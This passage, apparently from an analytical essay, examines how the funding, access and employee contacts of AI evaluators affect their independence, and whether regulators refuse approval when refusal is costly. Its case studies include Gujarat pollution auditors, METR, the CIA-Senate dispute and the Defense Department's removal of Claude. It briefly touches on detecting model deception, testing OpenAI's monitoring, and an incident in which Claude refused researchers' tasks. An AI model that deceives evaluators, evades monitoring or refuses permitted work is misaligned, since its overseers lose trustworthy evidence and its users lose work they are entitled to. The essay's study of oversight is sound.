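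The officials in the renewal case could start by picking ten days at random, without telling the company or the system, and paying outside analysts to reconstruct those days from the original logs and any records kept elsewhere. They could then compare the reconstructions with the system's own summaries. If the summaries left out something important on even one of the ten days, the officials would have no good reason to trust them for the rest of the year.

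## Does it matter who supplies the money, computers and premises?

Those outside analysts need pay, computers and somewhere to work. If the company under review supplies all of this, the analysts have reasons to please it. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence on whether such reasons change what reviewers report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

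Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports it to the state regulator. Normally each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this for two years at 233 plants, chosen at random from a sample of 473. The other plants carried on as before. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results.

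The new system had several parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers returned to a random selection of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

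Under the old system, the auditors' reports were mostly false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new system. This suggests that the auditors were responding to incentives that depended on who had hired them.

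The experiment cannot show how much of the auditors' greater honesty was due to the money. Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so auditors may have become honest because the plant could no longer dismiss them, because the fee now covered the cost of real measurements, or because an engineer might check their work the following week. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, but a comparison of the two years would also reflect anything else that changed between them.

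Most AI proposals copy only part of the Gujarat package. A common fund that assigns evaluators would reproduce the first two parts. Repeat checks are harder to arrange, since a second evaluator would need access to the same model, and developers often replace or withdraw models within months. The results would also be harder to compare, because two competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, while a chimney reading can be checked directly against the engineer's. The Gujarat auditors were often making numbers up, so the experiment is better evidence about deliberate falsehood than about the unconscious bias that worries many critics of auditing.

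### Who pays for AI evaluations

AI developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, which describes its abilities, its risks and the tests it went through. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) identified who carried out and who funded the evaluations in 75 public system cards. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders carried out the other 166 or so. The same few outside organisations appeared in the system cards of several developers, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

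These figures give every evaluation equal weight, so a short test by a company's own staff counts as much as a month of work by outsiders. They also depend on what evaluators and funders disclose. But they show that who pays outside evaluators is only part of the problem, because most of the published evidence about these models comes from the companies that built them.

METR has the strictest payment rule of the well-known evaluators. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the EU's AI Office. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading developers. This rule seems to have become stricter. In an online post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, was open to donations from such employees as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's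 funding.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*. An accountant would probably treat a large gift of a client's product much like a gift of money. METR could reply that it uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, so nobody gets richer from them. But if a company stopped supplying them, METR would have to pay for that use itself.

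METR could probably afford to pay the list price for models that anyone can buy. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and the free credits METR used in its OpenAI investigation were worth less than 1% of that. Paying would make its payment rule simpler to defend. METR could not buy access to unreleased models, however, because companies do not sell it.

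### What donors may want

The $71 million is more than five times METR's total contributions in 2024, which were $13.6 million according to CNBC (2026). An organisation that grows this quickly on donations has to persuade donors to keep giving at the new level, or lay off staff when the commitments run out.

METR's funding rule is meant to keep out AI companies' money. It covers the companies and their employees but not their investors, so it may still let in money from people who gain when the companies do well. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. This doesn't suggest that either man has pressed METR for a mild report, and METR has many other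 donors.

Donors can also bias an evaluator towards finding danger. Many donors fund AI evaluation because they fear a catastrophe, and METR describes its purpose partly in terms of the danger that humanity could lose control of AI. An evaluator with such supporters might find it awkward to conclude that a risk was small, or to spend a year on everyday harms that its donors consider less important. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources recur behind outside evaluations more often than chance would explain. If several evaluators with the same donors agree that something is dangerous, their agreement deserves somewhat less weight than it would if their funding were unconnected.

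Philanthropic funding still has an important advantage over payment by the company under review. A foundation that dislikes a report about Anthropic can stop giving next year, but it usually cannot shut the evaluator out of Anthropic's offices. An evaluator that gets its money from a foundation and its access from the company at least depends on two parties, which will often want different things.

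### Pooled funds and levies

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the levels of spending they considered in 2025, from $19 billion to $100 billion a year, a company would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected way to report interference.

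The scheme deals well with the incentive that did so much damage in Gujarat, because a company could no longer reward a lenient assessor with another contract. But if contributions rise with spending on AI, it creates a subtler incentive, because every assessor has an interest in that spending growing. An assessor who concluded that the whole industry should slow down would be recommending a cut to the fund. The effect on any single report is probably small, since one assessor's opinion seldom changes an industry's spending. Companies that contribute voluntarily could also agree to stop contributing, and they would be most tempted to after a run of unwelcome reports about all of them.

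A compulsory levy would stop a company from withholding money from the body that reviews it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose inspectors work inside power plants, recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. A plant's owner cannot choose the inspector or withhold the fee after a bad inspection. The Commission still depends on Congress to approve its budget.

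Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In an announcement quoted by CNBC, it said that it would itself pay Accenture because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come "from pooled or government sources". Some evaluators raise money from investors instead. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific work, is a for-profit company that raised $40 million in August 2026, and its investors will expect it to find customers.

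| Source of money | Example | Who can stop it | What the reviewer might hesitate to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewed party | Anthropic's payments to Accenture | The reviewed party | A serious fault at that company |
| Donors | METR | Foundations and wealthy individuals | A finding that the donors' main worry is unfounded |
| The reviewer's investors and customers | Vals AI | Investors and customers | Anything that drives away business |
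| A voluntary pool | The fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose | AI companies acting together | A finding that harms the whole industry |
| A compulsory levy | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Legislators | A finding that embarrasses the government |

Every source of money brings some pressure, but the pressures in the lower rows are less tied to any particular decision. A company that pays its own evaluator can put pressure on it over a single paragraph, while legislators usually have to change a budget or a law, which other people can see. It may be best to use several sources, so that the reviewer could survive losing any one of them.

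### Designing a test and being able to run it

Money does not guarantee that an evaluator can run a test. Adan and colleagues distinguish having money from being able to test in their PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence). *Power* covers who controls an evaluation. *Access* covers the terms on which evaluators can use the necessary computers, models and data, including how long they can use them and whether they need permission to publish. *Adequacy* is whether these arrangements are good enough for the job. *Independence* is whether evaluators can choose what to test, publish the results and continue their work without a supplier's approval.

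The framework divides power into two kinds. *Design authority* is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. *Infrastructure authority* is control of the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. Combining the two gives four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who designs the evaluation | Who controls the infrastructure | Projects among the twelve |
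|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders, or nobody | 5 |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | 0 |

All twelve projects are African. In one extractive collaboration, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans for a study led from Barcelona. African clinicians and researchers received co-author credit for collecting the images but had no role in the design or analysis. A shortage of computers did not keep them out, since the study needed only one consumer-grade graphics processor.

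Researchers on Uhura, a project by the African research community Masakhane, designed their own test of AI models in African languages but depended on OpenAI and Anthropic for access to those companies' models. They ran the test through the companies' commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI, and could see only what those services showed to any customer.

Two projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours of processor time for one study. SAfriSenti in South Africa had no external funding and used university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers. Neither project was expensive, which suggests that small evaluators can avoid depending on a developer's computers when the work is modest.

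This result warrants caution for two reasons. PAAI counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so evaluators who control their own infrastructure score higher partly by definition, as the paper acknowledges. It also counts a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. That is reasonable for one project, but none of the twelve had the permanent combination of computers, staff and mandate that would let it keep testing new models for years.

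The researchers also looked at three joint testing exercises by the international network of government AI safety institutes, to see whether poverty alone explained the pattern. In all three, the institutes that led the exercise also ran the models. Canada is a rich country, but like Kenya it has no recorded model runs in any of them. The EU's AI Office did the opposite in the third exercise, running tests that others had designed. The records don't show whether Canada lacked the power to do more or just had other priorities.

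The division of work may have affected the results. In the third exercise, which tested AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the scoring tools belonged to the institutes leading the exercise. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors, but they recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work.

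### The Senate staff who worked on the CIA's network

A reviewer with its own money, legal powers and research plan can still have trouble if it works on the reviewed party's computers. The US Senate's intelligence committee had this problem when it investigated the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects.

The committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to begin the investigation. It normally studied classified material in its own secure offices, but the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, wanted to keep these documents under the agency's control. The two sides agreed that committee staff would work in a building the CIA had leased in northern Virginia, on a separate computer network that the agency supplied. Part of the network would be reserved for the committee, and CIA employees were supposed to enter that part only to provide technical support.

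The CIA provided more than six million pages. Contractors read the documents before the staff could see them, which slowed the work. In 2010, the staff noticed that some documents they had received had disappeared from the network. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, later told the Senate that CIA personnel had removed about 870 documents or pages in February of that year and roughly 50 more in May. She said the agency first denied this, then blamed its technical contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal. The White House denied giving the order, and the CIA apologised.

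That year the staff also found drafts of an internal study, now called the Panetta Review, in which CIA employees had summarised the same documents. The study became more important after the committee finished its own report in December 2012, because the CIA's official response disputed several of the report's findings, including some that the Panetta Review supported. Committee staff took a printed copy of part of the review to a safe in the Senate because they feared it might disappear, as other documents had.

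CIA officials suspected that the committee's staff had obtained the review improperly. In January 2014, John Brennan, the CIA's director since 2013, told Feinstein that agency employees had searched the committee's part of the network to find out how the staff had got it. A CIA lawyer who had worked on the interrogation programme also reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. Feinstein said the committee's report named that lawyer more than 1,600 times.

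Feinstein made the dispute public in a speech in March 2014, and Brennan denied that the agency had hacked the Senate's computers. In July, the CIA's own inspector general found that five agency employees (two lawyers and three technical staff) had improperly gained or arranged access to the committee's files. Some CIA staff had also read committee employees' emails on the network. The inspector general concluded that the report to the Justice Department was based on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders.

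The CIA's defenders reasonably argue that the agency had a duty to investigate a possible leak of classified documents, and the Justice Department decided not to pursue either side. A review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment for the five employees. It found that the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed on who could look at what. If so, they shared a computer network for years without settling the question most likely to cause trouble.

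The committee depended on the CIA for security. It accepted the agency's network because the agency insisted that this was the way to keep the documents safe. This also let the agency's technical staff read the committee's work, and gave the agency a reason to do so whenever it thought something had gone wrong. The committee's staff could discover for themselves that documents were missing because they remembered having them. They learned about the agency's search from Brennan, and could not easily have discovered it on their own.

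The committee still published a highly critical summary of more than 500 pages in December 2014, after months of argument over redactions. It could do this partly because it needed the CIA for little besides the documents. The Senate paid the committee's staff, the committee had its own safe, and the Constitution protects what senators say on the Senate floor. An AI evaluator in a similar dispute would have few of these advantages.

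Reuters reported that METR's team at Anthropic, for example, works on company hardware. There is no sign that Anthropic has looked at the team's private notes, but if it suspected a leak, it would have good reason to search its own laptops, as the CIA did. A contract could say in advance who may open the evaluators' files, require an outside witness for any search, and let the evaluators store their drafts elsewhere. In the renewal case, the AI system that protects the authority's network could presumably read the officials' drafts at any time, including a draft refusal.

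Reviewers also take on new risks when they run their own systems. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models in March 2026, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A small evaluator that lost a developer's secrets might never get access to another company. This gives developers a fair argument for keeping their secrets on their own machines, but not for being able to read the evaluators' notes.

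### What OpenAI's employees may tell a reviewer

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees willing to explain what they are looking at. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the incident inside OpenAI.

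The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes what led to the dismissals. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the attack. The company dismissed all three researchers about a week later. Greenblatt denies giving the site confidential information, and has since joined METR.

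OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers because they broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company also said that the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It has not published the details. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

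The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni said that in the final call, OpenAI complained of too much talking to outside safety organisations. OpenAI told Korbak only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he replied that talking to METR was his job. In Wang's case, OpenAI instead cited repeated access to an executive's email. Wang said this access had been left open after a request to remove it, and reported opening one sensitive message by mistake.

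Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence about former employees that it cannot fairly publish, or it may have used a leak inquiry to get rid of inconvenient people. Even if OpenAI is entirely right, its remaining employees now know that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs after an inquiry into their contacts with an outsider. If they do not know exactly what was allowed, the safe choice is to tell evaluators less. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Wang worried staff would be too frightened to tell auditors "what's really going on".

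A company does need some control over these conversations. An employee who could tell an outsider anything could give away a design worth billions of dollars, and a promise to speak only to evaluators would be hard to enforce. It is more useful to ask whether employees know the rules beforehand. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has partly done this. The Journal reported that the company told employees they should share information with METR, except for listed categories such as the architecture of its models. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff.

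OpenAI has continued to work with METR since the dismissals, which the researchers had feared it would use as an excuse to stop. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood. In November, OpenAI signed its agreements with METR and three other assessors. But Apollo often needs OpenAI's confirmation before it can publish what employees say, so an employee who tells Apollo something unwelcome has to expect that OpenAI may hear about it.

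### Which supplies a reviewer could replace

Money seems the easiest to replace, because a dollar from a foundation or a levy buys the same things as a dollar from the company under review. Ordinary computing is nearly as easy to replace if the evaluator has the money. Premises are harder because of the secrets involved, but a neutral secure site is possible. Unreleased models, internal logs and employees' knowledge have no substitute, so an evaluator can get them only if the company consents or the law compels it to provide them.

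An evaluator can sometimes make up for limited access with more of another resource. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by training small AI systems as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, its access to the internals of the model it was checking, and the number of questions it could ask, then looked for combinations that worked equally well.

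Whether auditors gained more from extra questions and computing or from access to the model's internals depended on the task. Extra questions and computing helped more when they had to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. When they had to detect lies by language models, only access to the first hidden layer, one of the internal stages of a model's processing, was crucial, and extra questions and computing helped modestly. Access was decisive when they had to catch a developer passing off the model's response to one question as its response to another, because asking more questions is of limited use if the developer may be swapping the answers.

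These were controlled tests, and the models in the fairness and cheating tasks were tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for the systems that METR examines. The pattern is still plausible, and it is awkward for reviewers, who can most easily do without a company's help when they already trust its answers. If they suspect the company of manipulating the evidence, they need access that only the company can give.

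Nobody has yet run an experiment on AI evaluators like the one Duflo and colleagues ran on auditors in Gujarat. A pooled fund could do so by letting some companies choose their evaluators and assigning evaluators to others at random, then sending a second team to repeat part of the work in both groups. To separate the effects of payment and repeat checks, which the Gujarat experiment could not do, the fund would have to vary them independently. Because there are so few leading developers, it would also need to include many smaller companies or run several evaluations at each company. It would also be useful to know whether employees tell evaluators more in private than with a colleague present, and how often evaluators drop a question because a company has refused the data. Evaluators could start recording these dropped questions now, without waiting for a funded experiment.

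## Do reviewers refuse when refusal is expensive?

A regulator that refuses authorisation may have to close a power station, whereas an evaluator who drops a question loses one piece of evidence. People who hold the fourth view expect the regulator to look hard for a reason not to refuse. One of the best-documented tests of that prediction comes from Ohio, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order in 2001 to close a nuclear plant but never issued it.

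### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

Early in 2001, operators of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks around some of the metal nozzles that pass through a reactor's lid. If such a crack went all the way round, the nozzle could shoot out and the reactor could lose its cooling water. In August, the NRC asked the twelve plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Inspecting meant shutting down the reactor. By late November, FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant, was the only owner still holding out. It wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for 30 March 2002.

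All six of the other plants with the same design had found cracks, which was strong evidence against waiting. The NRC's head of reactor regulation wrote that public safety "cannot be assured" without the inspections, and the staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year.

FirstEnergy said that an early shutdown would mean closing the plant twice within a few months and exposing inspectors to extra radiation, and that specialised inspection equipment was scarce. It also warned that north-western Ohio might run short of electricity in the winter. Shareholders would bear most of the financial loss, because deregulation had made it harder for power companies to pass such costs on to customers.

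On 27 November, a senior NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy, said the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked what the company could offer to avoid it. That afternoon, FirstEnergy offered to close the plant on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and take some other precautions. The next day, the NRC's staff voted on the offer, and three of them preferred the shutdown order. A manager then called a second vote on the narrower question of whether a nozzle was likely to fail before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC accepted the offer.

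The February inspection found cracks in five nozzles, none of them immediately dangerous. But during the repairs, workers discovered a hole in the reactor's lid. Acid from the cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a lining three-eighths of an inch thick to hold the water in.

The NRC's inspector general concluded in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that the delay was driven "in large part" by a wish to spare FirstEnergy expense. The staff had also come to demand absolute proof of a fault before closing a plant, although the law let them act whenever they lacked reasonable assurance that it was safe. They kept no record of how people voted and took a year to write down their reasons for the decision.

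The five commissioners unanimously rejected most of this. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that safety came first, and that the staff had agreed to the delay only after their experts found no significant danger in it. The inspection had proved those experts right about the cracks. Nobody at the NRC had known about the corrosion, so Meserve thought it unfair to judge the decision by what the corrosion later revealed. He said the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy offered no good justification. The commissioners accepted only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the company's promises.

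The inspector general's office defended its report but said critics were reading too much into it. An official there told ENR, a construction magazine, that the office had not concluded that the staff sacrificed public safety or gave too much weight to money.

Meserve's point about hindsight is fair, since the staff's forecast about cracks was correct. But one purpose of an inspection is to find problems that nobody has forecast, and an inspection by the deadline would probably have found the hole six weeks earlier. The two votes also suggest how the expense of refusing can affect a decision without anyone being dishonest. The draft order rested on a lack of assurance that the plant was safe, whereas the second vote was about whether an accident was likely, and a plant can easily fail the first test but pass the second.

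GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, found in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether a plant should shut down, so it had used guidance meant for licence changes. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the report lacked balance.

Refusal would also have been easier than some of the staff believed. One senior official worried about having to defend an order in court. But FirstEnergy's president later told the inspector general that the company would have closed the plant by the deadline if the staff had called to say they were still unconvinced. The head of reactor regulation confirmed that the company had told the NRC this.

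After workers found the hole, the plant stayed closed until March 2004, according to CBS News. The regulator had hesitated over a few weeks of shutdown before the damage was visible, but afterward it kept the plant closed for two years.

### Why prosecutors did not indict KPMG

In 2005 the US Justice Department had to decide whether to indict KPMG, an audit firm that normally reviews others. KPMG had sold tax shelters that produced at least $11 billion in false losses for wealthy clients.

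Three years earlier, the department had indicted Arthur Andersen over its destruction of documents about Enron. Andersen lost its clients and collapsed, leaving four large firms to audit nearly all of America's biggest companies. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005, too late to save the firm. If KPMG had also collapsed, thousands of employees who had nothing to do with tax shelters would have lost their jobs. Many companies would also have had little choice of auditor, because the rules stop a firm from auditing a company to which it sells certain other services.

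In August 2005, the Justice Department agreed to postpone its prosecution of KPMG and drop the charge if the firm met the agreement's terms. KPMG admitted wrongdoing, paid $456 million, closed part of its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, said publicly that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. Prosecutors dropped the charge in January 2007.

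This looks like an approval that the department had no real choice but to give, but KPMG was not treated leniently. An indictment might have hurt the public, but it would have hurt the firm far more, and KPMG could not count on prosecutors to avoid one. The threat was, if anything, too effective. A federal judge later found that prosecutors had pressed KPMG to stop paying its former employees' legal fees, and dismissed the charges against thirteen of them. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2008.

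Nobody knows whether an indictment would have destroyed KPMG. Andersen was already losing clients over Enron before it was indicted, so its collapse is weak evidence that an indictment would destroy a healthier firm. But prosecutors could find out only by indicting KPMG, and if it had collapsed, they would have had no replacement for a fifth or more of the market.

### Renewing Section 702 under a deadline

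Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, so the surveillance programme would end unless lawmakers voted to keep it. They renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, each time within about a day of a deadline. Officials warned that the country would lose intelligence without it. More than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme, according to government figures in WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

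Critics wanted officials to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages, partly because FBI analysts had improperly searched for people involved in racial justice protests and the January 2021 riot at the Capitol. In 2024, a warrant requirement failed in the House of Representatives by a vote of 212 to 212. Congress still tightened the rules on searches that year, so the deadline gave critics some leverage, though less than they wanted.

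The 2024 renewal ran until April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that Congress failed to agree on a longer renewal and approved a ten-day extension three days before the deadline. After the spring's short extensions, the House rejected another in June by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed on June 12.

Lawmakers could let the surveillance law lapse partly because the surveillance would not stop. A court approves the programme each year, and its March approval remained valid for another year. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the National Security Agency's top lawyer, said the lapse was not a "horrific risk" but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible. Some telecommunications companies had warned they might stop cooperating. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance,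 replied that they would still have to obey or face fines of $250,000 a day.

The vote was also a poor measure of opposition to the programme itself. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) attributes the failure partly to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, who had no known national security experience, as acting intelligence director. Democrats refused to support an extension until Trump withdrew him. An outsider who saw only the vote could not tell how many members objected to the surveillance and how many to Pulte.

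### The Defense Department stops using Claude

The US Defense Department's use of Anthropic's Claude may be the closest real counterpart to the renewal case. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, both relied on the model and decided whether its systems could run it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department and cloud companies tested each new version before approving it for use. Anthropic could not see the department's questions to Claude, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department had it.

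American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that by early 2026 it was "widely embedded" in military and national security platforms. CBS News reported that the defence department's order to remove it covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The order suggests where officials thought Claude might be, but does not show how much it was used there.

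The dispute began when the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI made possible. The department answered that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful military operations. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or consider using emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

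Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Some civilian agencies blocked Claude that day. On 2 March, after the ban, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

The Defense Department had six months to ramp down its use of Anthropic. An internal memo in early March allowed exemptions beyond that for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A comparison of memos in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows that the deadline moved from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. Contractors also had trouble identifying which of their programs used Claude, because software companies often build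 on one another's products.

Anthropic challenged the ban under two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Lin noted that Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat, and that officials kept negotiating with it afterwards.

In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department in the other case. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, according to the majority, the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. The judges saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the law did not require bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of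 War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. Lin had considered the same incident and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

In October, the department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request in November.

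The department therefore gave up a system it relied on, during a war, in about eight months. It had other suppliers, as Hegseth had told Anthropic. But Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the replacement supplier, OpenAI, accepted the department's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash, so switching suppliers can bring back part of the original problem. Outsiders would need to know how many exemptions the department granted and what work it did worse without Claude before concluding that the switch was easy.

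The case is weaker evidence about safety reviews. The department's leaders were angry with the supplier, and a fault found in testing was not their reason for removing Claude. Officials may accept losses out of anger that they would not accept over a worrying test result. Anthropic's own refusal was more clearly based on safety. The company told the court that the ban could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

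### Grounding the 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, had to decide twice within five months whether to ground Boeing's 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, it warned pilots about the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

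The second Boeing 737 MAX crash came on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on the 12th. That evening, the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding it. Canada acted on the morning of the 13th, and the FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon. US airlines could not fly it again until late 2020, and Boeing lost around $20 billion.

The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency had waited for data, and that satellite tracking and wreckage had now linked the two crashes. This is reasonable, since regulators who ground aircraft on a hunch will sometimes be wrong. But the Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that an FAA engineer had roughly estimated a more than 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, and that managers had not reviewed the estimate when the FAA decided to wait.

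The MAX was a small part of most American fleets, so airlines could fly older aircraft instead. By 13 March, most of the world's other regulators had also grounded the MAX, which made refusal less damaging to the FAA's reputation and continued approval much harder to defend.

| Decision | Available substitute | What had already happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, November 2001 | Electricity from other plants | Similar plants had found cracks | Ran six weeks past the deadline |
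| Davis-Besse, from March 2002 | Electricity from other plants | Workers had found the hole | Closed for two years |
| KPMG, 2005 | Three other large firms | The firm had admitted wrongdoing | No trial, but heavy conditions |
| 737 MAX, late 2018 | Older aircraft | One crash | Kept flying |
| 737 MAX, March 2019 | Older aircraft | Two crashes, and bans abroad | Grounded for 20 months |
| Section 702, June 2026 | A court approval with months to run | A dispute over privacy and an appointment | Lapsed |
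| Claude, 2026 | Other companies' models, after a delay | A dispute over contract terms | Removed |

At Davis-Besse and with the 737 MAX, the regulator first allowed operation to continue and refused only after visible damage, although the available substitute was much the same both times. A substitute therefore makes refusal possible but does not give anyone a reason to refuse. Congress and the Defense Department refused without a disaster, but both had political reasons and months before they would feel the full effect. None of these refusals was simultaneously expensive, immediate in effect and based mainly on a warning from a test.

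That could be because such refusals are rare, or because they seldom become famous, since a refusal that prevents an accident leaves nothing to investigate. Likewise, nobody would have investigated the phone call to FirstEnergy if the reactor's lid had been sound. Hardly anyone remembers that the NRC let another plant, D.C. Cook Unit 2, run 19 days past the deadline that same autumn.

A fairer sample would include every request for more time that a regulator received over ten years, with the cost of refusing each one and the result. The NRC's twelve high-risk plants are a very small sample of this kind. Ten of them inspected or agreed to shut down in time, some because they already had a shutdown planned. The other two asked for more time, and the NRC granted both requests.

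### Making refusal less expensive

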